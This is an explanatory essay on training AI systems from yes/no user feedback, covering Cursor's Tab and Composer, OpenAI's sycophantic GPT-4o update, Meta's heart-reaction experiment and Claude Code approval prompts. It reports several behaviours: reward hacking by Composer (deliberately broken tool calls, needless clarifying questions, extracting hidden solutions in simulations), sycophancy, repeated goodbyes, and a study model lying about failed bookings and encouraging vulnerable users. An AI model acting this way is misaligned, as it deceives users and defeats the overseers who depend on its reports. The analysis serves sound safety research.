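Yes/no feedback works best when a learner has few options and people react often to what it does. In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, Suhr and Artzi (2022) used this kind of feedback to train a program to play a computer game in which two partners collect sets of matching cards. A person typed instructions, and the program carried them out by moving forward or backward, turning left or right, or stopping. As it moved, the person could press one button for good and another for bad.

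The training used a policy gradient, with the feedback on each action as Ψ. Suhr and Artzi assumed that people took 0.2 seconds to react, and credited each press to the action under way at that earlier moment. This gave 63% of actions a reward. Most of the others were given the reward of the next rated action, if there was one within eight steps, which raised the figure to 82%. About 7% of the rewards were wrong.

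The program had first learned from recordings of human pairs. Over 11 rounds of play and retraining, the share of instructions it followed correctly rose from 66.7% to 82.1%. Some of the gain came from players learning what to ask for. When people later played with the first and last versions without knowing which was which, the two scored 70.4% and 83.6%, so training accounts for about 13 points. In a second experiment, a version that learned only from praise reached 76.8% in the fourth round, while one that also learned from criticism reached 81.0%. The program could make good use of a bare "no" because it had five possible actions and a typed instruction to guide it.

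### When to show a suggestion

Cursor, which makes the code editor of the same name, became part of SpaceX in August 2026. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it in the editor. The programmer can press the Tab key to accept the suggestion or keep typing to ignore it. The model runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, so it handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson and colleagues.

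Often nobody could predict the next edit, and a wrong guess is a distraction. So Tab also has to learn when to show nothing. Suppose Cursor wants a suggestion to appear only if the programmer is at least 25% likely to accept it. It can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing the suggestion earns on average

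$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The average reward for showing a suggestion is above zero exactly when *p* is above 25%, so Tab can learn when to show one without having to output *p*. A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted gets 0.15 on average, so training makes Tab more likely to show it. One with a 10% chance gets −0.15, so training favours showing nothing.

The same method works for any threshold *t*, with a reward of 1 − *t* for an acceptance and −*t* for a rejection. The more obvious rewards of +1 and −1 would train Tab to withhold every suggestion with less than a 50% chance of acceptance. Rewards of +1 and 0 would not train it to withhold any, because rejections would carry no penalty.

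GitHub Copilot, an older coding assistant, used a separate filter to decide when to show suggestions. In 2022 the programmer Parth Thakkar found that the filter scored each situation on 11 features, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead wanted the model that writes the suggestions to stop producing bad ones.

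Why 25% and not 15%? Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, derive the threshold from the programmer's time:

$$p^* = \frac{\text{time to check} + \text{time spent waiting}}{\text{time to write it after rejecting} - \text{time to edit it after accepting}}$$

If a suggestion appears instantly, takes 2 seconds to check and 2 seconds to tidy up, and would take 10 seconds to write by hand, showing it saves time on average when the chance of acceptance is above 2/(10 − 2), or 25%. If it takes 4 seconds to check, that threshold rises to 50%. Using one threshold for every suggestion is therefore a simplification. Cursor says its real reward also takes into account the size of the suggestion and the chance to jump to another part of the code and suggest more there.

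A rejected code suggestion is as ambiguous as a rejected email. The code may be wrong, or the programmer may be thinking about something else. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) found in pilot studies that people who rejected a suggestion within 0.3 seconds had not read it. Mozannar and colleagues had 21 programmers review 1,096 Copilot suggestions and label what they had been doing at the time. A model given these labels predicted acceptance correctly 84% of the time, compared with 62% for one without them.

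This ambiguity does little harm to Tab's decision, because Tab should show fewer suggestions in situations where programmers usually dismiss them, whether they dismiss them unread or because the code is bad. When acceptance is 25% likely, a yes or no also carries 0.81 bits of information on average, far more than a verdict on one email in 1,024.

### Why the clicks have to be fresh

Tab's policy gradient needs on-policy data, meaning feedback on the current version's suggestions. Suppose that at some point in a file, the old version suggested A 80% of the time and B 20%, and training reverses those percentages. Four-fifths of the old feedback is then about A, which the new version rarely suggests.

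A trainer can correct for this by counting each old click on A a quarter as much and each click on B four times as much. However, a few clicks on B may then make up most of the total weight, and a careless one distorts the training more. Suhr and Artzi reweighted old reactions this way but never let one count more than once. Reweighting also can't show how users would react to a suggestion C that the old version never made, because there are no reactions to reweight.

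Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step. Tab handles 400 million requests a day, or roughly 25 to 33 million in that time, though it doesn't show a suggestion for all of them. Few other developers could repeat this, because they lack both the traffic and a product whose users judge each output within seconds.

### Fewer suggestions, about as many accepted

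The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the one before it, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These are the company's own measurements, as are its later ones for Composer. Multiplying the two gives

$$0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$$

so with the same amount of traffic, users accepted almost exactly as many suggestions as before. Cursor doesn't publish its actual acceptance rate, but *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) gives about 30% for the cloud-based suggestions in JetBrains' editors. If Tab started there, then out of every 1,000 suggestions, users accepted 300 and rejected 700. The new model would show 790, of which users would accept 303 and reject 487.

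That is 30% fewer unwanted suggestions with no loss of accepted ones, which is a real improvement for someone who sees them all day. But a higher acceptance rate alone doesn't show that a model has improved, because a filter that also hides useful suggestions can raise it. Mozannar and colleagues calculated the effect of a filter that would have hidden 53% of the Copilot suggestions in their data. Programmers would have rejected 91% of the hidden ones anyway, but they accepted only 22.5% of all suggestions, so the other 9% of the hidden ones make up a fifth of everything they accepted. The acceptance rate would still have risen to about 38% by this arithmetic. (Mozannar and colleagues estimate 46%, which they expect is too high.)

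Tab's figures also don't show whether the accepted code got better. Most of the gain may come from Tab learning when not to make a suggestion. Some rejected suggestions are useful, for example when they remind a programmer of a function's name.

### Acceptance favours short fragments

Acceptance is a better guide to whether to suggest code than to which code to suggest. Suppose each line of a suggestion has an independent 90% chance of being right, and the programmer accepts the suggestion only if every line is right. A one-line suggestion then has a 90% chance of being accepted, and a ten-line suggestion has a 35% chance. Under Tab's simple rule, the average reward is 0.65 for the one-line suggestion and 0.10 for the ten-line suggestion, even though the longer one could save much more typing.

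Mozannar and colleagues looked for this bias toward short suggestions in a model trained on 535 programmers' use of Copilot to predict which suggestions programmers accept. They took 164 programming problems with known solutions, cut each solution off at every possible point so that every candidate was correct as far as it went, and checked which candidate the model rated highest. When the model was given only the problem description, the top-rated candidates were of all lengths. When it was also given the first lines of the solution, the top-rated candidate was in the shortest fifth for more than 60 problems and was a single token for at least 40. Copilot's own suggestions may have been short, which would explain part of the result. Cursor presumably adjusts for size to counter this bias.

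### Composer: from a keypress to a whole task

Composer is Cursor's coding agent. A user describes a task, and Composer reads files, edits them and runs commands until it has a result. A single acceptance or rejection can therefore cover a lot of code. In a set of test tasks from Cursor's own engineers, described in the company's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median request was 390 characters long and the median solution changed 181 lines of code.

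Composer gets most of its training in simulated coding environments, where programs can score the results. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, says Cursor added training on real use because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Simulations also have flaws that a model can learn to detect. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Composer's research lead Federico Cassano says the model sometimes works out that it is in a fake environment and tries tricks to get a better reward.

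The live version of the training resembles Tab's. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current model, turns users' reactions into rewards and updates the model. It then tests whether the new version has become worse at anything, and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours. Even with data this fresh, the rewards are noisy, and progress requires large batches.

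No single keypress means "yes" to a finished task, so Cursor looks for other signs of approval. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe two measures the company uses to compare versions of the software around its models. One is the share of the agent's code that is still in the project after fixed intervals. For the other, a language model reads the user's next message. If the user moves on to the next feature, the agent probably did its job, and if they paste in an error report, it probably didn't.

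Live training of Composer 1.5 raised the share of edits that stayed in the project by 2.28% and lowered the rate of dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Cursor doesn't say whether these are relative changes or percentage points. The distinction hardly matters for the edits, since a share of 70% would rise to 71.6% if the change is relative and 72.3% if it is in percentage points. It could matter a lot for the messages, since a rate of 10% would fall to 9.7% or 6.9%.

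### Two ways to avoid a bad mark

Composer also learned ways to increase its rewards without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands it uses to open files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward.

A discarded example produces no update, so nothing rewarded the broken calls directly. They probably spread the same way as the formal style in the email example, which became more likely when the user rejected a chatty draft. Suppose Composer makes a proper attempt 95% of the time and a broken call 5% of the time on some type of hard task. If a proper attempt fails and gets a reward of −1, a training step of the same size as in the email example raises the chance of a broken call to 5.5%. As long as most proper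 attempts fail, that chance keeps growing. Discarding the broken calls would also have made Composer's average reward look better than it was. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data and counting them as negative examples.

The second trick was harder to recognise because it looked like good behaviour. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Cursor wants questions when a request is ambiguous, and most agents ask too few. But because of what the company calls a quirk in the reward, the reward kept favouring questions however often Composer asked them, and the share of replies with edits would have collapsed without intervention. Through monitoring, staff noticed that the share was falling and changed the reward to stabilise it.

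Tab can also avoid a penalty by showing nothing, which earns 0. Cursor intended this, because the programmer can just keep typing. But a Composer user has asked for work, and a question leaves that work undone. Cursor hasn't published Composer's reward, but if it had used Tab's numbers and given 0 for a question, Composer would do best to ask whenever its edit had less than a 25% chance of success, even if the user's answer couldn't improve those odds.

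### Do real users expose such tricks?

Cursor accepts that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users, because a model can exploit any step between a person's reaction and the reward. But it argues that hacks are also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want their software to work, so if the reward captures what they want, raising it makes the model better. Each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report" that helps Cursor improve the training.

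The argument is strongest for tricks that annoy users in a way that affects the reward. If Composer fakes a result and the user complains, the complaint can lower the reward for faking. Composer's two tricks avoided this penalty. In one, Cursor discarded the examples that would have counted against the trick. In the other, Composer asked needless questions instead of making an edit that the user could reject. Users must have noticed some of these questions, but Cursor says it discovered the problem through monitoring.

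Monitoring can also catch cheating in simulations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature deleted from a project. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and extracted the definition of a deleted function from it. In another, it decompiled Java files to reconstruct a piece of outside software. Cursor caught both with automated monitoring. Realism is therefore a stronger reason to use live users than their ability to catch cheating.

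For Composer 2.5, Cursor also added feedback more specific than a yes or no. A single reward at the end of a long task can show that something went wrong, but it doesn't reliably show where, and one bad tool call among hundreds barely affects it. Cursor inserts a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a reminder of which tools are available, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities for that message. It then trains the model to produce similar probabilities without the hint. For the other messages, it uses only the reward for the whole task.

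### Accepted, then deleted

Tab receives its reward when the programmer accepts a suggestion, but people often change their minds soon afterwards. In *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026) followed 5,831 completions that 1,141 developers had accepted in another coding tool, using models from 2024 and early 2025. Within 15 minutes, the developers had abandoned 31% of them. In 21% of cases, the first edit removed the completion. Under Tab's simple rule, each abandoned completion would have earned the full 0.75. Most developers either kept nearly all of a completion or got rid of it, so checking again after 15 minutes would catch many of these changes of mind.

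*Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (Davalos and Zhang, 2026) reports even higher removal rates in logs from short laboratory tasks. Of 452 accepted code completions, 62% were gone by the end of the task and only 14% survived intact. In a separate set of logs from people writing stories and essays with an AI, 93% of the AI's text, measured in characters, survived. One possible reason is that people can find faults in code by running it but have no similar test for prose. The tasks, the people and the ways of measuring survival also differed, so the contrast is only suggestive. It is still a reason for caution about using survival as a reward, since text can survive because nobody checked it.

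Code that has passed a review seems to last longer. *Will It Survive?* (2026) tracked 648,959 lines from 2,794 pull requests, which are batches of changes that a project's maintainers review before merging. Developers did not modify the agents' lines sooner than human-written lines in the same projects. A merge is a more considered "yes" than a keypress, which may explain part of the difference from the completion studies. Code from some assistants lasted longer than human code, but only when every pull request counted equally, whatever its size. A follow-up, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), argues that the result depends on such choices of method.

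### Code that nobody read

Some users accept code without reading it. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 55 programming students an assistant that occasionally made a deliberately wrong suggestion, such as counting down when the program needed to count up. Students who accepted a larger share of all suggestions also tended to accept more of the wrong ones (a correlation of 0.73). Some correlation is expected, because anyone who accepts everything will accept the wrong suggestions too. But this is a problem for training, because a user who accepts everything gives no information about the code, and Tab's rule still counts each acceptance as a success.

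Experienced programmers are generally more careful. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 75% of developers said they read every line of AI-generated code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI and then discarded all of its changes, though a log of that hour could still include several acceptances.

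Security flaws are the hardest for this kind of feedback to catch, because the code still works. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) examined AI-written changes to build files, which control how a project turns its code into a finished program. Some changes put passwords or other credentials directly in the file, or used insecure web addresses. Maintainers merged most of the AI-written changes, usually with few edits. A flawed change can stay in a project for months, so a measure of whether edits persist would also count it as a success.

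Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, which makes a five-hour training cycle possible. If Cursor waited long enough to learn about a leaked password, it would be training on reactions to a model it had replaced hundreds of versions earlier. A security scanner could penalize flaws immediately, but only the kinds that someone had already thought to look for.

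## GPT-4o in April 2025: training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people. A programmer who accepts bad code will often find out when it fails to run, but people who ask a chatbot for advice may never learn that it was wrong, so their approval depends more on whether they liked the answer.

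In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), the longer of the company's two accounts. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning that it told users what pleased them instead of what was true or useful. Besides flattering them, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. When one user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT said the plan "has potential". The example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

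Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. This reduced the problem without retraining. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. According to the company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It hasn't published an experiment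 that removes one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed to the shift. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams who investigated blamed the weight given to exchanges that users had liked.

The late-March version that OpenAI rolled back to was also sycophantic, but the company kept it for its gains in maths, science and coding.

### Why the tests missed it

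The new version generally did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which score a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. These users liked it, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, they were more likely to come back each day.

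Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before release said this one felt slightly off. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too quick to validate users and prolong the conversation. OpenAI released it anyway because of the A/B test results.

The A/B test was a poor check for this fault. It compared models by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two answers, and how much people used them. If training on these ratings teaches a model to flatter, flattery will also raise its ratings in the test. The test could show that users approved of the new version, but not that they had good reason to. After the release, users complained that ChatGPT was giving them lavish praise they hadn't earned. Their descriptions identified the fault, which no number of thumbs-down clicks could have done.

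### From a thumb to a changed model

OpenAI has not published its exact method, but there are two common ways to train on thumbs. One is to fit a reward model that estimates the probability *p* that a user will like an answer. For each rated answer, the trainer adjusts the reward model to reduce

$$-\log p \;\;\text{after a thumbs-up}, \qquad -\log(1-p) \;\;\text{after a thumbs-down}$$

As in RLHF, this prediction serves as the chatbot's reward. The reward model uses whatever helps it predict the click, which may be the answer's accuracy or its cheerful tone.

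The other way is to train the chatbot on the clicks directly. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, describe a method that needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each answer. It keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, π<sub>ref</sub>, and measures how much more likely training has made an answer *y* to a message *x*:

$$r = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

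The loss, which training tries to lower, is then

$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma(\beta(r-z_0))\big] & \text{if people liked the answer}\\ \lambda_U\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-r))\big] & \text{if they did not}\end{cases}$$

The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, β controls how quickly the loss levels off, and the two λs weight approvals and rejections. The reference point *z*₀ estimates how far the model as a whole has drifted from where it started. Training lowers the loss by raising a liked answer by more than this general drift, or by pushing a disliked one below it. The name refers to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

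The shape of σ also means that examples far from the reference point hardly affect the model. This protects it from some careless clicks, because an approved answer to which the model assigns a very low probability may be mislabeled. But it can also prevent the model from learning from a rare and valuable example.

KTO matched or beat a standard method that needs pairs of answers, on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. It still worked with ten undesirable answers for every desirable one, provided that approvals counted for more. So a model can learn a lot from binary labels. But most of the labels in these experiments came from splitting comparisons into a good and a bad answer, which is a cleaner source than live clicks. When people disagree about an answer, KTO in its default form favours the majority. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that the people who give feedback may not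 represent everyone who uses the model.

### What a thumb mixes together

A user may click thumbs-up because an answer is correct, because it agrees with them, or because they are in a good mood. Most users don't rate answers, and those who do may differ from the rest.

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to confirm that they can cancel a contract without notice, when the contract actually requires 30 days. One answer wrongly agrees, and the other points out the notice period. If each answer goes to 1,000 users in this position, the clicks might look like this:

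| | Agreeable but wrong | Correct but unwelcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 900, who don't notice the error | 700 |
| Thumbs-up | 45 (5% of them) | 21 (3% of them) |
| Dissatisfied users | 100, who notice the error | 300, who dislike the news |
| Thumbs-down | 20 (20% of them) | 18 (6% of them) |
| Share of thumbs that are up | 69% | 54% |

A reward model that predicted these clicks perfectly would score the wrong answer 0.15 higher. Collecting more such clicks would only make that estimate more precise. If click rates stayed the same but the share of users who noticed the error rose from 10% to about 18%, the wrong answer would lose its lead. Thumbs are therefore better evidence about a spreadsheet formula, which users can try immediately, than about a contract.

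The weight on the thumbs matters too. Suppose the primary signal scores the correct answer 0.10 higher. If the thumbs get weight *w* and the primary signal gets the rest, the correct answer's lead is

$$0.10(1-w) - 0.15w$$

With a 20% weight on thumbs feedback, the correct answer scores 0.05 higher than the wrong one. Above 40%, the wrong answer scores higher. But if two answers are equally accurate and one adds a compliment, the primary signal may give them the same score, and then any weight on thumbs feedback favours the answer with the compliment.

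People sometimes reward agreement that is bad for them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model higher on quality and trust than a less sycophantic one, and said they were more likely to use it again. The sycophantic model also left them less willing to repair a conflict with another person.

But people don't always prefer the more agreeable answer. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets of human choices between answers. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, but ties were the most common outcome in all three. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right.

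When the user had made an invalid moral claim, the difference was 23.4 points in favour of agreement on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote for the better of two answers. It was 2.3 points against agreement in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries designed to study diverse values. Both the conversations and the people differed between the datasets, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues reasonably conclude that the result depends partly on who gives the feedback and what they think they are judging. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is a quick personal reaction, which is closer to the Arena vote.

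### Meta's experiment with hearts

Meta has published a much fuller account of training on users' reactions, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used the heart, or "Love" reaction, that people can add to a reply from Meta's chatbot. About 0.1% of replies get one. They chose it partly because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week, though this correlation doesn't show that hearts cause people to stay.

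They trained a reward model on a million replies, a tenth of which had hearts. A reply without a heart counted as a negative example, even though most users never react to anything. They then trained three versions of Llama 3 70B, a Meta language model. The weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) were the same for all three, but the weight on hearts differed. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

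| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts received | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose 28%, from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 replies. The increase was largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship, and the most visible change was a more cheerful tone. The method also lowered the helpfulness score by 16%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the method maintained helpfulness.

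The goodbyes were reward hacking. People often give a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, so in the training data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. The reward model learned to score farewells highly, although users were rewarding the conversation that came before. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the one that gave hearts more weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish.

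The reward model predicted hearts from real users very well. Across ten earlier chatbots, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts. Yet it was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised appropriate refusals. Predicting hearts more accurately would not necessarily fix either fault, because users may well give hearts to pleasing falsehoods and withhold them from justified refusals.

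Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also has a high helpfulness score. This is safer than adding the scores together. In the contract example, a minimum standard for accuracy would rule out the wrong answer however many users liked it, as long as the accuracy signal could detect the error.

### Learning which users to mislead

Training on approval can also lead a model to treat different users differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. A language model played the users and supplied the feedback. After each batch of conversations, the researchers used KTO to train the model on the best- and worst-rated ones, then collected new conversations with the updated model.

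In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to give negative feedback when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, it often told them the booking had succeeded.

In another setting, users told a chatbot acting as a therapist about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs. The researchers made some of these users "gameable", meaning that they approved when the chatbot encouraged them to act on the urge. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their background details and encourage them, while giving the others appropriate advice.

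Even if only 2% of users are gameable, a model can get more reward by treating them differently. Suppose these users rate encouragement +1 and good advice −1, and everyone else does the reverse. Giving everyone good advice scores an average of 0.98 − 0.02, or 0.96. Giving the gameable 2% encouragement and everyone else good advice scores 1.00. Training can find the second policy because it adjusts the model's answers to each kind of situation separately. An A/B test would show slightly higher approval, and the harm would fall on a group too small to affect the averages.

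Safeguards helped only partly. Mixing in standard safety data barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better. In the booking setting, though, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. Scores on existing sycophancy tests often did not change after the harmful training.

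The study used 2024 models and simulated users designed to reward bad behaviour, so it doesn't show how often real users would reward it, or that this happened with GPT-4o. More generally, it shows that a developer can't dismiss a harmful pattern of approval just because few users show it.

### Was the fault in the signal or its weight?

OpenAI did not conclude that it should stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which it says "is often useful" because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It also says that interpreting the feedback correctly was its own responsibility. The software developer Willison, in a commentary also called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to put test results ahead of the judgment of experts who had chatted with the model. He was also surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using thumbs in this way for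 the first time. OpenAI said in its first account that it already used thumbs to teach its models, so what changed may have been the form or strength of the signal.

OpenAI's defence is right but incomplete. In the contract example, thumbs ratings do no harm at a low weight, and most people who notice the error and rate the answer will give a rating that points towards it. But adjusting the weight only works if some other signal counteracts the flattery. The defence is stronger for thumbs-down than for thumbs-up, because staff could read the conversations that users disliked and find out what went wrong, without rewarding the model for the ones users liked.

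### Sycophancy after the rollback

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B results looked good. It also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that on an offline sycophancy test, where lower is better, the main chat model scored 0.052 and GPT-4o scored 0.145. In early tests with real users, the rate of sycophantic replies fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

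OpenAI still trained on user behaviour, but for the narrower task of choosing which GPT-5 model should answer a message. A router made this choice, and the company kept training it on signals such as when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness.

In October 2025 OpenAI updated the default model again, with help from more than 170 mental health experts. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says the update cut unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80%. Some users had complained that GPT-5 was cold. That month, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Daily use is a slower signal than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but flattery may increase it too, by bringing people back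 to the chatbot.

Sycophancy has not gone away. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including the models behind the leading chat products of September 2026. Every model gave more points in favour of what the user was already inclined to do than against it, although sycophancy did not trend upwards over time. Some of that support may have been deserved. Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted only agreement that the facts didn't justify, and found that placing a profile of the user just before the question increased such agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. This fits OpenAI's remark that memory made the problem worse in some cases.

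Sycophancy also has sources other than training on approval. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models at each stage of their training. Most of the sycophancy was present after the models had learned from existing text and example answers. Training on preferences then raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Those models learned from pairs of answers rather than from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, so the result doesn't rule out that thumbs data made GPT-4o more sycophantic. But it does suggest that developers would still have to correct sycophancy if they didn't use thumbs data.

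Sycophancy rates from different tests are hard to compare. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of one sycophancy test, cites evidence that a model's measured rate changes substantially when the user's claim is rephrased as a question. It also notes that most tests rely on an automated judge that nobody has checked against human judgments of sycophancy.

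## Claude Code: approving or denying an agent's actions one at a time

Programmers who use Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can reject an action before the agent takes it, whereas ChatGPT users rate an answer after reading it. In Manual mode, Claude Code shows a permission prompt before most actions that would edit a file, run a command or access the network. These prompts work like the approval gate on an email agent.

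The user can also click "don't ask again", or write a rule that lets the agent run the project's tests without asking. Unlike an ordinary approval, which covers one action, a rule also specifies which later actions are approved.

Anthropic also offers a plan mode, in which the agent studies the project and writes a plan, but doesn't edit the source code until the user accepts the plan. The user can rewrite parts of it, or answer "No, keep planning" and say what to change.

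### Why people reject plans more often than commands

Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The answer to a permission prompt therefore carries at most 0.19 bits on average by the entropy formula, and the answer to a plan at most 0.96. The true figures are probably lower, because many answers are predictable from the contents of the command or plan. A session can include a hundred prompts and only one plan, so the prompts could still supply more information in total. But the formula doesn't distinguish careless clicks from considered ones.

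Anthropic takes the gap as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. That may be true, but a plan also contains many decisions. Suppose it contains 16, and the user has an independent 3% chance of objecting to each. The chance of at least one objection is

$$1 - 0.97^{16} \approx 0.39$$

so people could reject 39% of plans without reading them any more carefully than they read commands.

Plans also give people more to object to. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and before-and-after views of edited files are the most informative things agents show for approval, while the usual prompt shows a single line with a command. Rejecting a plan is also the normal way to revise it, and it wastes little work because the agent hasn't started carrying it out. People who turn on plan mode also usually want to review a plan.

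The 97% figure doesn't show much about whether users pay attention either. If 3% of commands should be denied, a user who reads every prompt and never makes a mistake will approve 97%, but so will a user who denies 3% at random.

Users' settings are better evidence that the approval prompts wear people down. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point turned off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to prompts after seeing too many. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. The study concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust, so designers shouldn't treat it as a request for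 fewer checks.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 incident reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent approve everything automatically. In 31, the approval prompt didn't give enough information, typically because it showed the command but not what the command would do to the user's files. Permission prompts had similar problems before agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites 2012 research showing that few people read or understood the permission screens that appeared when they installed software.

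### One dangerous command

To test people's attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew it was an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

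The testers denied 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, which it calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published figures are enough to work out how the two overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester denied it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If every command had needed approval from both the tester and auto mode, the share blocked would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%, so an inattentive person adds almost no protection to a good automated check.

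Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue would explain the drop, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the switch at random, so the later group may have included more people who had clicked quickly from the start.

The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had no code or data of their own to lose. Developers with something at stake might catch more. But knowing that their work was being evaluated should have made the testers more careful. These differences could change the 13.6% substantially, but they would have to be enormous to close the gap with 89%.

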